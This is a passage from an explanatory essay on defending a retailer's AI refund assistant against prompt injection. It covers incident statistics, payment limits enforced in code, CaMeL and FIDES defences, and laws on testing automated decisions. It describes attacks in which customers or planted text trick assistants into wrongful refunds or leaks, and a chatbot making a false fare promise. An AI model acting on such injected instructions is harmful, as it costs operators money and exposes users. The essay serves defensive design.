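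Plausibility is a poor guide to which stories are true. The fast-food stories sounded reasonable because Rufus did answer questions unrelated to shopping. The Instagram story sounded absurd, and Willison wrote that he had trouble believing it until he saw that several sources had verified it. It also began with videos and screenshots on social media, but unlike the fast-food stories, it was confirmed. TechCrunch checked the mailbox, Meta admitted the flaw, and a company lawyer then put the number of victims in a legal notice.

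A certifier who collects incidents should record who confirmed each one and how. Otherwise, a faked screenshot would count as one failure, the same as a breach notice.

### How long a failure can last

Confirmed cases can show how long a failure continues in practice, which a test before launch can't. At Meta, 44 days passed between the first recorded breach and the discovery. Rein reported its findings to the unnamed retailer on 13 March and says the flaws were still there on 16 July, 125 days later.

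Meta might have taken even longer to find the flaw if the hackers had been discreet. Krebs on Security reports that word of it spread through several Telegram channels on 31 May, the day Meta says it discovered the problem, and that hackers defaced two prominent accounts that weekend. The flaw had been in use since April, presumably by people who attracted less attention.

The retailer can use these durations to estimate how much it could lose. If one customer an hour used a trick that pays $200, and nobody noticed for 44 days, it would lose about $211,000.

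The retailer's losses might also be harder to notice than Meta's. An Instagram user who loses an account has reason to complain, but a customer who gets a refund they weren't owed doesn't. The payment also looks like thousands of others, so the assistant's failure can continue until somebody checks the records. For the same reason, public reports probably overrepresent stolen accounts relative to wrongful refunds.

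### Why incidents don't give a success rate

The number of failures an operator discovers is roughly N × p × d, where N is the number of attacks, p is the share that succeed and d is the share of successes that the operator notices. The operator sees only the product of the three. Suppose the retailer discovers ten wrongful refunds in a month. If it noticed every success, it might have had 1,000 attacks with a 1% success rate, or 10,000 attacks with a 0.1% success rate. If it noticed only one success in five, it might have had 1,000 attacks with a 5% success rate. The same ten refunds are therefore consistent with success rates that differ by a factor of 50.

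Meta's notices list 20,225 users whose accounts someone probably entered, but not how many requests the tool received or correctly rejected, so any attack success rate calculated from them would be a guess.

Collecting more incident reports doesn't show how often attacks succeed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts events involving AI into incidents, where harm has occurred, and hazards, where it could. For example, an AI-generated note in the OECD's *Meta Faces Legal and Privacy Backlash Over AI-Driven Instagram and Smart Glasses* (2026) classifies a lawsuit over addictive features as an incident because it concerns harm that has already happened. These labels help people find cases and sort them by severity. Calculating a success rate would also require counting the attacks that failed, and people are unlikely to report something like a failed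 attempt to get a refund.

Organisers of public prompt injection contests log every attempt, but the entrants are competing for prizes against an assistant set up for the contest.

An operator can estimate the total number of failures better than a public database can, because it has the logs. The retailer could estimate d, the share of wrongful refunds that its fraud staff notice, by planting 50 among the real ones without telling them. If they find 20, they notice about 40%, and the ten real cases they discovered suggest about 25 in total. Because the sample is only 50, the 95% range for d runs from about 26% to 55%, so the total could be from 18 to 38. Allowing for chance in the number of real cases discovered would widen that range. The estimate also assumes that real cheats are as easy to spot as the planted cases, which is optimistic if the best attacks leave records that look legitimate.

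Estimating N requires reading conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is hostile, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten, and a reader may not recognize a customer who lies well as hostile. A model could screen the logs first, but the same stories that fooled the assistant might fool it too.

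## Limits enforced outside the model

An operator that can't measure how often attackers fool its assistant can still limit the damage from each successful attack. It does this by assuming that anyone can get the model to attempt anything, and by enforcing the important rules in ordinary software that controls the model's access to money.

David C recommends this approach in the December 2025 post contrasting prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy, the label Bradbury gave Meta's assistant, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks instead of waiting for a fix. The safeguards to rely on are deterministic, giving the same answer to the same request however persuasive the conversation was. A language model may be unsuitable if a business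 can't tolerate the remaining risk.

### The refund desk in ordinary code

Suppose the retailer's model can't pay anyone. It can only send an order number and an amount to a payment program, which holds the only key to the retailer's payment account. The program pays if all of these are true:

1. The customer has logged in. (The program takes their identity from the login, never from the conversation.)
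2. The order belongs to that customer, is less than 30 days old and has had no earlier refund.
3. The amount is above zero and no higher than $200 or the price paid, whichever is lower.
4. The money goes back to the card or account that paid for the order.
5. The day's refunds, including this one, stay within a fixed total.

Each of these is a yes-or-no question about the retailer's records. An attacker's wording can influence which order and amount the model sends, but it cannot change the answers.

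Testers can check such a program far more thoroughly than they can check a model. For an order that cost more than $200, the decision on a single refund depends on the amount, the order's age and three yes-or-no facts: whether the customer is logged in, whether the order is theirs and whether it has already been refunded. Trying every amount in cents from −$5,000 to $5,000, every age in days up to ten years and all eight combinations of the facts takes about 29 billion checks, or about 50 minutes at ten million checks a second.

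The daily total depends on the order of events, so it needs a short proof instead. The total starts at zero. The program pays a refund only if the total so far plus that refund is within the limit, and it updates the total in the same step. Each payment therefore leaves the total within the limit, so the total can never exceed it.

The proof has conditions that a careless programmer could break. A negative refund would lower the total and make room for more payments. If the limit is $130,000, the total is $129,800, and two $200 requests arrive together, a program that reads the total for both requests before updating it will pay both and exceed the limit by $200. Neither the proof nor the exhaustive test covers the system around the program. If the assistant can also reach an old refund tool built for phone staff, an attacker can bypass every check, much as hackers did through a separate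 code path at Meta.

### The worst possible day

The daily limit has to be high enough to cover honest customers' requests. If the retailer's 50,000 valid requests a month average $60, it pays out about $100,000 a day, so it might set the limit at $130,000. It could then lose up to $130,000 in a day if every payment went to a cheat.

This guarantee is loose, but the retailer can tighten it by setting a separate, smaller limit for claims it can't verify. A carrier's record can often confirm that a parcel never arrived, so the program could require one before paying for a lost parcel. For damage, the retailer usually has only the customer's word. If damage claims make up a quarter of the total, or $25,000 a day, their daily limit could be $32,500.

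| Limit | Worst-case daily loss | What the figure assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One total for all refunds | $130,000 | Nothing about the attackers |
| Separate total for damage claims | $32,500 | The carrier's records are right |
| One refund per customer | $6,600 | Only 33 hostile customers a day |

The last figure again relies on a guess about the number of attackers, so the middle one seems the best basis for a bounded-loss claim. That limit still lets attackers hurt honest customers, because 162 false claims of $200 would use up nearly all of the day's allowance for damage, so the program should pass later claims to staff instead of refusing them. It should also count refunds over the previous 24 hours, since a total that resets at midnight allows two days' losses within a few minutes.

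### Plans written before the data arrives

A few obvious rules can cover refunds, but an assistant that reads email, searches files and sends messages can take many more actions, and whether one is proper may depend on where the information behind it came from. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, addresses this by splitting the work between two models.

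Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain the design in *CaMeLoT*. Suppose a user asks the assistant to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and send him a message:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the channel, and writes a short program for the whole task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the channel's messages.
3. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the messages and returns an email address.
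4. The interpreter tags the address with its source and with who may see it.
5. Before the message goes out, a policy written in code inspects the tool, its arguments and their tags, and allows or denies the call.

An attacker who posts an injection in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the program existed before either model read the post. The attacker may still trick the quarantined model into returning the attacker's address as Bob's. The tags let a policy refuse to send messages to that address because it came from an untrusted source.

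Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the assistant's plan before any tool runs. Their software turns the plan into a diagram of every path it could take, then uses a model checker (a program that examines all the paths) to test rules about the sequence of steps. For example, a shop might require the assistant to look up a purchase before issuing a refund. The method simplifies loops, which can make it reject some safe plans but won't make it miss a violation inside a loop.

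CaMeL's protection comes from its design, but nobody has proved that the design tracks every flow of data correctly. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) describe two leaks in CaMeL. In one, CaMeL marks a variable as secret only if a secret causes the program to change it, so an unmarked variable can reveal the secret by staying unchanged. They built an alternative with a computer-checked proof that such leaks can't happen beyond stated exceptions. Attacks on a simulated banking assistant still succeeded in two of 1,296 runs. That needn't contradict the proof, which guarantees correct tracking but not that the operator chose the right labels and exceptions.

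### Labels that travel with the data

Microsoft's FIDES lets the assistant decide what to do as it works. *Information-flow control*, Microsoft's paper, describes how the system uses the technique of that name. The software labels each piece of data by how trustworthy it is and who may read it. Data derived from several pieces takes the most restrictive combination of their labels, so a summary of one trusted and one untrusted email is untrusted. Before each tool call, a policy engine checks the labels and allows the call, blocks it or asks a person.

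Taint tracking alone would soon leave an assistant unable to act, because one untrusted email would taint everything that followed. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial solution, which stores untrusted results in variables that the main model can pass along without reading. If the main model needs information about the contents, it can query a quarantined model that answers in a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy can then accept a yes or no from an untrusted email while rejecting free text, which could contain an attacker's instructions.

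The guarantee covers direct flows of data. Someone who can see which tools the assistant calls may still infer a little about what it read. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because preventing it would block too much ordinary work.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic assistant and none against FIDES with its policies on. The zero excludes a few attacks that the policies permitted or that only altered text. The researchers also labelled a field as untrusted if some attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels matched the places where the attacks would appear. An operator has to choose labels without knowing where attacks will appear.

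Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES, originally a research project, in the company's Agent Framework in May 2026.

### The cost in completed tasks

The table gives the share of honest AgentDojo tasks that Costa and colleagues saw completed when nobody was attacking, with GPT-4o as the model.

| Assistant | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
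|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policies | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic, with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

A better model recovers some of the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and newer models would probably do better. But many of the banking tasks ask the assistant to read a file and follow the instructions in it. A policy against acting on untrusted text must, by design, block those tasks whichever model is running.

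Estimates of how many tasks CaMeL completes vary. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025), which proposes improvements to it, gives its completion rate on AgentDojo as 67%. The developers of a rival system reran CaMeL for *SecureClaw* (2026). None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 honest tasks, compared with 59 for their own system. They had to adapt CaMeL's code for the comparison, which may explain part of the gap. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of banking tasks it completes. CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that the median task took 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output as with no defence.

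These figures may make designs that plan ahead look better than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentDyn* that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an assistant to change its plan after seeing new information. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this, in shopping, software and daily life, and found that CaMeL and similar defences lost much of their usefulness. Customer service is closer to these new tasks, since the right next step often depends on what the order record contains.

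### When the user is the attacker

For the refund desk, the more serious problem is that CaMeL trusts the user's request. If a dishonest customer asks for a refund, the privileged model will write a program that requests one, and CaMeL will run it unless a policy contains the shop's rules. Tallam and Miller suggest screening the first message for suspicious phrases, but that brings back the kind of filter David C warns against, because an attacker can always rephrase.

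FIDES also labels users' messages as trusted by default, although an operator can change the label. Changing it doesn't help the retailer much, because a policy that bars untrusted text from influencing payments would then block every refund, honest or not. Under the default label, the same policy would block no refunds, including dishonest ones.

A better rule for this case is that a model reading someone's words should have no more rights than that person. David C takes this rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. At the refund desk, the order tool would return only the logged-in customer's orders, and no argument could make it return anyone else's. If someone hadn't logged in, the assistant would have only a stranger's rights, so it could send a recovery code to the address on file but not to a new one. This would limit account changes in the way a dollar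 cap limits refunds.

The rule doesn't settle whether the assistant should issue the refund, because customers have no right to approve their own. The assistant is using some of the retailer's authority, and an attacker who has taken control of the model can effectively use it too, limited only by the five checks. The retailer should therefore ask whether it would offer the same refund on a self-service page with those checks and no assistant.

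### How often the checker misses

Some rules have no perfect check. Alpay and Alpay (2026) provide a way to calculate the remaining risk in *AgentSecBench*. The chance that a forbidden action goes ahead is at most

r × (q × p + (1 − q) × δ)

Here q is the chance that the attacker's text reaches the model, p is the chance that the model then proposes the forbidden action, and δ is the maximum chance that it proposes the action without having seen the text. The checker misses at most a fraction r of the forbidden actions the model proposes.

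At a refund desk, q is 1 because the assistant has to read what customers write, so the bound is r × p. In the simulated shop that Hashemi Rad and colleagues built, assistants took an improper action in 17.3% of attacks on average. At that rate, 12,000 hostile conversations a year would lead to about 2,080 wrongful refunds without a checker and 21 with a checker that misses 1% of them. If the retailer assumes that every attack succeeds against the model, p is 1 and the bound with the same checker is 120. If code can decide a rule perfectly, r is zero, so the bound is zero however the model behaves.

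Measuring r is difficult because ordinary code doesn't miss violations at random. It catches some kinds every time and others never, so an attacker who finds a gap can keep using it, and for that attacker r is 1. An average miss rate from last year's attacks could therefore be far too low for next year's. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues added code checks, improper actions fell only to 8.4% of attacks, as if the code missed about half of those actions. Attackers do have to search for a gap, and David C advises operators to log failed tool calls and respond to them, because they may be early stages of an attack.

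Alpay and Alpay tested the other parts of the formula on two very small models, with a harmless user and injections in the material the models read. In the tests involving tools, the unprotected models proposed the forbidden action about 94% of the time. Marking the outside text as data reduced this to 69%, and removing the forbidden tool's name from the text reduced it to zero. Each condition had only 16 attacks, so the 95% upper confidence limit for that zero is 17%. They didn't test a checker that acts after the model proposes an action, so they didn't measure r.

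### A certificate for the model's reply

There is also a mathematical certificate for what a model writes, but it covers much less than the word "certificate" suggests. SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreaks, makes several copies of each prompt, changes some characters at random in every copy, and takes a majority vote on whether the replies are harmful. It works against attacks that depend on an exact string of odd characters, because they fail when a few of those characters change.

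The original certificate assumed that an attack always fails once k characters have changed. In *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found that this is too strict, because success rates fell gradually as more characters changed and didn't reach zero. They assume instead that an attack still works with probability at most ε after k changes. If each altered copy defeats the attack with probability α, the chance that at least half of N copies do is

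Σ C(N, t) α^t (1 − α)^(N−t), summed from t = N/2 (rounded up) to N

In their worked example, an organisation wants to stop 95% of attacks of one type and accepts an ε of 5%. From their measurements, they derive a k of 6 and conclude that ten copies are typically enough. With those numbers, α is at least about 93%, so the formula gives a success rate well above 99.9%.

That result holds only if every attack is equally fragile, which an average can't establish. If 5% of attacks always survive the changes and the rest never do, the average is 5%, but extra copies don't stop the ones that survive. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the votes, and they tested two seven-billion-parameter models, which are small by current standards.

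Even a perfect version of SmoothLLM's certificate would be of little use to the retailer, because the certificate depends on the form of the attack. If a customer writes in plain English that a supervisor approved the refund, the model will probably still understand the message after SmoothLLM changes a tenth of the letters. A payment program, by contrast, rejects a $201 refund however the customer asked for it.

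### Promises, judgment and faulty rules

The payment program would block a $5,000 refund, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from promising one. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as harmless by default, and Tallam and Miller point out that CaMeL doesn't inspect the assistant's final reply. Air Canada's experience suggests that such a promise can cost a company money. The retailer could have code write the sentence that states the decision and the amount, though the model might still contradict it later in the reply. Bad advice is harder to limit, because a cap on payments doesn't help if the assistant tells a customer that a lamp with a frayed cord is safe to use.

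Checks in code also can't replace judgment. Whether a lamp arrived cracked, or whether an insurance policy covers a slow leak, may depend on a photograph and the customer's account. Restricting a quarantined model to a yes or no stops an attacker from passing instructions through it, but an attacker at a refund desk needs only a false yes, which is worth up to $200. The separate limit on damage claims caps the total loss but doesn't make any single decision more accurate.

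Most of these checks can only block actions, so they don't detect a refund that the assistant should have made and didn't. The method of Nikolaou and colleagues can express some rules that require an action, such as a rule that every open ticket must eventually close. But it needs the whole plan in advance, and a service conversation rarely has one.

The rules may be wrong, and code will then apply the mistake consistently. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), for example, tested safeguards for customer-service assistants. With no safeguard, an airline assistant correctly handled 86.5% of the tasks with forbidden requests and completed 43.3% of the permitted changes. Fixed code checks raised the first figure to 96.9% but cut the second to 21.2%. A language model that reviewed each proposed change did better on both, with 100% and 44.2%. In the simulated shop, by contrast, code helped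 honest customers more than a second model did, so neither kind of checker is always better.

Kang and colleagues' own system guides the assistant through each procedure and completed even more of the permitted changes, 58.7%. However, it doesn't enforce the kind of limit that a bounded-loss claim requires, because an assistant that ignores the guidance can get a blocked change through by immediately trying it again.

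A shop's rules may be easier to enforce in code than those of some other businesses. Kang and colleagues found that only 3.6% of the requirements in their retail policy had to be met in a particular order, compared with 54% for a telecom company. Software can often check the rest when the assistant proposes a change. Restrictions also interfere less with an assistant that has a narrow job. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) quotes researchers from several companies and universities whose designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks". A refund assistant doesn't need that ability, though a general office assistant would be much less useful without it.

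Before turning on the checks, the retailer can run last month's 50,000 valid refunds through the payment program and review the ones it blocks to estimate how many honest customers the checks would block. This test doesn't require running a model, so the retailer can repeat it whenever someone edits a rule.

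## How the law uses test evidence in automated consumer decisions

The retailer has been testing its assistant for its own benefit, but regulators and courts may also want to see the results. How they can use them depends on the law. Some laws require a company to test before launch. In Texas, a company can escape liability for a violation that it found by testing. Advertising law requires evidence for product claims, which a test can supply. Other laws entitle consumers to a notice, an explanation or a human review, regardless of how well the assistant did in tests.

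Very few of the rules written for AI apply to an ordinary refund assistant. They mostly cover decisions about credit, jobs, housing, health and public benefits, and they mostly protect people whom a system wrongly turns down. A successful injection usually causes the opposite error, in which the assistant approves an attacker's request that it should have refused.

### Which assistants are high-risk in Europe

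The EU's AI Act requires testing only for high-risk systems, many of which are listed by use in Annex III. As worded in Statewatch's *Annex I*, the list's credit-scoring entry covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness, except those that detect financial fraud. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives examples of systems that the entry covers and systems that it doesn't.

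| What the assistant does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Scores applicants for a consumer loan or mortgage | Yes |
| Explains a loan form, or how an answer might affect approval | No |
| Handles complaints about a refused loan | No, unless it also assesses creditworthiness |
| Assesses an applicant's risk for life insurance | Yes |
| Decides whether a health-insurance claim is valid and how much to pay | No |
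| Decides who qualifies for unemployment benefit | Yes |

The row on insurance claims is surprising. The Commission accepts that a claims decision might affect what people get from their insurance, but says the entry on insurance covers only risk assessment and pricing. A false claim can be worth far more to an attacker than a $200 refund, but the Act classifies systems by the harm they could do to people's health, safety and rights, so the amount an attacker could steal doesn't affect the classification.

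Annex III doesn't list retail refunds, so the retailer's assistant normally isn't high-risk. It would be if the retailer also let it score customers for instalment credit. It would still be high-risk if an employee approved each decision, or if the terms of use restricted that use but the marketing promoted credit decisions. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports both positions from the European Commission's proposed guidance on classification. They could still change, because the Commission put its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) out for public comment and hadn't adopted a final version by 20 November.

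Since 2 August 2026, the refund assistant has had to tell customers that it is an AI, unless that is obvious. This duty applies however well the assistant resists prompt injection. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency* gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that displays a notice at the start of the conversation, and puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

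### A threshold chosen before the test

If the retailer started selling on instalments and its assistant scored the applicants, the retailer would be a provider, the Act's term for a company that puts an AI system into service under its own name. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, providers must test a high-risk system before launch against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose.

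That is almost a bounded-rate claim. The retailer has to choose the threshold before testing, so it can't pick one afterwards that the assistant happened to meet. But the Act doesn't specify a number. With a threshold of 10%, the retailer could pass after 29 attacks if all of them failed, while a threshold of 0.1% would take about 3,000. An inspector who preferred the stricter threshold would have to argue that 10% doesn't suit a credit decision. Article 9 also lets the provider decide the confidence level, the attacker's skill and the number of tries. A threshold of 1% per attempt would mean little for an assistant that an applicant can attack a hundred times.

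The article does not explicitly prohibit a provider from repairing the assistant and restarting the count until 300 attacks in a row fail. However, the provider must document its risk management and continue it throughout the system's life, so an inspector would have good grounds to ask about abandoned counts.

The Act allows some remaining risk if it is "judged to be acceptable", so NIST's theorem wouldn't make compliance impossible even if its announced conclusion were right. The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks by design "in as far as technically feasible", which makes it hard to justify leaving a rule in the system prompt when ordinary code could enforce it. If a program reads an applicant's income from a bank record, for example, the applicant gains nothing by typing a false figure into the chat.

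It's less clear that Article 9 covers an applicant who tricks the assistant into granting a loan. The article is about risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and this attack mainly costs the lender money. An attack that exposed another applicant's file would fall under it much more clearly. But the tests must also show that the system meets the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, including security.

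Under the security rule on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems must resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. A customer typing into the chat window is allowed to use the assistant but not to rewrite its rules, so it's debatable whether the phrase covers a customer who attempts direct injection. If it doesn't, the rule has the same gap as OpenAI's public definition of prompt injection.

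The broader reading seems better to me as a matter of drafting.

The same article requires measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", whoever wrote them, and calls for resilience to errors that arise when the system interacts with people. The duty doesn't apply yet, so courts haven't had a chance to rule on it.

Article 15 also requires providers to declare the system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but it does not require them to declare attack success rates. A shop that bought a credit assistant could therefore learn how often the assistant scores honest applicants correctly, but not how often attackers fool it.

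*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's amendment to the Act, may give more help to a provider that rents its model. It requires the provider and its model supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The provider could use this requirement to ask for the supplier's prompt injection test results, or for notice before the model changes.

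### Who checks the results, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out an internal procedure in which providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own systems. Some biometric systems need a notified body, which is an outside organisation authorised to assess products, but credit scoring does not. The Commission can extend outside assessment to credit scoring later. For now, the people who chose the threshold and ran the attacks can also decide that the assistant passed.

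The provider has to repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". This trigger is too loose for a certificate, because a provider might not consider a new sentence in the system prompt substantial. Replacing the model is more likely to require a new assessment, though that may depend on what the provider planned for in the first one.

These requirements don't apply to credit scoring until 2 December 2027. The amendment postponed the date by 16 months, partly because the technical standards were late, and the European standard on AI cybersecurity is still a draft. Systems already in service when the requirements take effect are exempt until their design changes significantly. A retailer that launched its credit assistant on 1 December 2027 could therefore skip the Article 9 tests until it made such a change. Developers often replace their models, so the exemption might not last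 long, but the amendment doesn't specify whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

If a high-risk system falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, and meets that law's conditions, regulators will treat it as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, so the manufacturer doesn't have to prove the same thing twice. The manufacturer's declaration under that law still has to cover the Article 15 requirements, so a declaration that covers only ordinary software flaws shouldn't be enough.

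The retailer therefore needs test evidence to properly complete its assessment for the credit assistant, but that evidence won't give it immunity. If attackers later fool the assistant, a regulator can still conclude that the threshold was too lenient or that the testers ignored an obvious attack.

The amendment adds a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026, deals more directly with users who get round safeguards. A provider can break it without intending such output if the output is foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks adequate safeguards. According to the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the output, taking foreseeable circumvention into account. The provider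 must also correct misuse that people observe or report.

One successful jailbreak wouldn't prove a violation under that standard, but a repeatable one that the provider ignored probably would. Lawmakers who wanted a prompt injection rule for service assistants could reasonably copy the standard, since it lets tests count as evidence without requiring that every attack fail.

### Government benefits and bank models

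Canada requires its federal departments to test automated decision systems. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says the directive covers administrative decisions made fully or partly by a system, such as assessing applications for permits and benefits. An April 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required departments, before launch, to set up processes to test the data and the model for unintended bias. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* says amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing and monitoring.

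Bias tests and injection tests detect different failures. An assistant could treat all honest applicants alike and still grant a benefit to anyone who typed a convincing false instruction. A department whose assistant does well on bias tests would therefore have met part of its duty but learned little about how well the assistant resists attacks.

US banking regulators took a broader view of testing in their 2011 guidance on model risk. They told banks to monitor models in use and to have them validated by people who were independent of the developers and had enough authority to challenge them. Independent validation would address the main weakness of self-assessment in the EU. But the guidance defined a model as a method that turns data into quantitative estimates, which fits a credit score much better than a chatbot's reply. Regulators can also replace guidance without new legislation,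 so a bank needs to check whether the current version covers language models.

### A defence for violations found by testing

Section 552.105(e) of the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, protects defendants from liability if they discover a violation through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". Texas doesn't require companies to test.

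The testing clause protects a company only if its testing finds the violation. If 700,000 attacks on an assistant all fail, the clause gives its owner no protection when a violation is discovered later. Another clause protects a company that learns of the violation from someone's feedback. The testing clause doesn't mention repairs, but a separate section bars the state from suing if the company fixes the violation and documents the fix within 60 days of a notice.

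The defence covers only violations of the same chapter, and most of these depend on what the company intended. The chapter forbids companies to deploy AI with the intent to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. It also forbids them to develop AI solely to infringe constitutional rights. Other sections deal with sexual material, biometric data and social scoring by government. None of these provisions covers fraud against the company that runs the assistant.

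An injected refund would therefore rarely violate the chapter. Even if a customer got the assistant to encourage a crime, the retailer wouldn't have deployed it for that purpose, and section 552.105(e) also protects a defendant when another person uses its system in a prohibited way. The testing defence would be more useful to a government agency, because an agency's duty to tell consumers that they are dealing with an AI doesn't depend on intent. If the agency's red team found a way into the chat that skipped the notice, the agency would have discovered an actual violation through testing.

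Tests can still matter in a Texas investigation. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, which created the chapter, applies to anyone who does business in the state. After a complaint, the attorney general can request a company's evaluation metrics, the system's known limitations and a description of its monitoring. A report of a serious weakness that nobody fixed could then reflect badly on the company. But the state can't seek a penalty over a system the company hasn't deployed, so recording failures before launch carries little risk.

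Colorado's 2024 AI act had a similar defence with stricter conditions. A company had to cure the violation it found and follow a recognised risk-management framework. Levi and Ghaemmaghami explain in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* that the state repealed the act in May 2026, before it took effect, after opposition from industry and the federal government. The replacement, due to apply from 1 January 2027, relies on notice, explanation and human review.

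### Advertising an assistant as injection-proof

A supplier that sells assistants to shops may want to advertise its test results. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against deceptive advertising, expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If the advertisement refers to a particular kind of proof, such as a test, the company needs at least that proof.

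The FTC applied this principle to DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work was as good as a human lawyer's. The final order, issued in early 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer. The order was a settlement, so it binds only DoNotPay and no court ruled on the allegations, but it shows other companies what the FTC expects.

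"Injection-proof" means that no attack works, and no number of failed attacks on a model can support that claim. A supplier with no tests would be in much the same position as DoNotPay. A supplier whose assistant had resisted 3,000 test attacks would have a better case, but still not enough evidence to use the word. It could honestly advertise that none of 3,000 attacks of a described kind succeeded. It could also claim that no customer can make the assistant pay more than $200 at a time, if code enforces that limit and testers have checked every route to the payment tool.

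The tests also have to match the product's use. In 2025, the FTC acted against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, Workado had built the detector for academic writing, and independent tests found it only 53% accurate on general text. A supplier could easily repeat this mistake by using a developer's prompt-injection score to advertise an assistant that handles refunds. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, did far better in OpenAI's tests of direct attacks than in TACT-Bench's simulated shop.

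Of these areas of law, advertising is probably where a good test record helps an ordinary refund assistant most directly. Whether a claim in a brochure is lawful or deceptive can depend on whether the right test supports it.

### Decisions that people can challenge

Colorado's new act covers technology that materially influences decisions about lending, insurance, housing, jobs, education, health care or government services. A company must tell people that it uses such technology. If the outcome is bad for someone, the company has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's role in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the company must provide as far as is commercially reasonable.

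A good test record removes none of these duties. Tests matter only indirectly, because developers must tell the companies that use their technology about its known risks and limitations, which could include a red team's findings. Companies must also keep a record of the version used for each decision for three years. An investigator could use that record to check whether the testers had attacked the same version that was used to turn someone down.

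European law has had a similar right for longer. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a company makes solely by automated means and that have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company can make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender relies heavily on the score.

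A refused $200 refund probably isn't significant enough to qualify. An applicant who is refused a loan can ask for a human review without showing that the system is unreliable, and the lender can't decline on the grounds that 99.9% of its decisions are correct. The preamble urges companies to minimise errors, so tests may help show that a lender was careful, but they don't remove the applicant's right to a review.

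Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies make significant automated decisions in more circumstances than before, though the limits are tighter when they use sensitive data such as health records. Even if a system has good test results, companies must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

California's privacy regulations require a business that uses automated technology for a significant decision to notify people beforehand, give them an explanation on request and, in many cases, let them opt out. Businesses already using the technology have until January 2027 to comply. A business often doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the authority to change the result. The regulations cover areas such as lending, housing and employment, so they shouldn't apply to an ordinary shop refund.

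Under US credit law, a lender that turns down an applicant must give the main reasons or explain how to get them. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. Saying that the lender's model passed a security test wouldn't be enough either.

These rights make testing with honest customers more important than the attack results alone might suggest. If a lender added a second model to check each decision, as in TACT-Bench, every honest applicant it wrongly blocked could be entitled to an explanation. The true reason might be that the model flagged a possible attack, but the lender would have trouble defending that if the applicant had only pasted in an oddly formatted payslip.

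An attacker whose injection fails against the assistant can still request human review and tell the reviewer the same lie, so testers should attack the review as well as the original decision.

### Liability for what the assistant says and does

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot said the customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after travel. The airline refused a refund and argued, among other things, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

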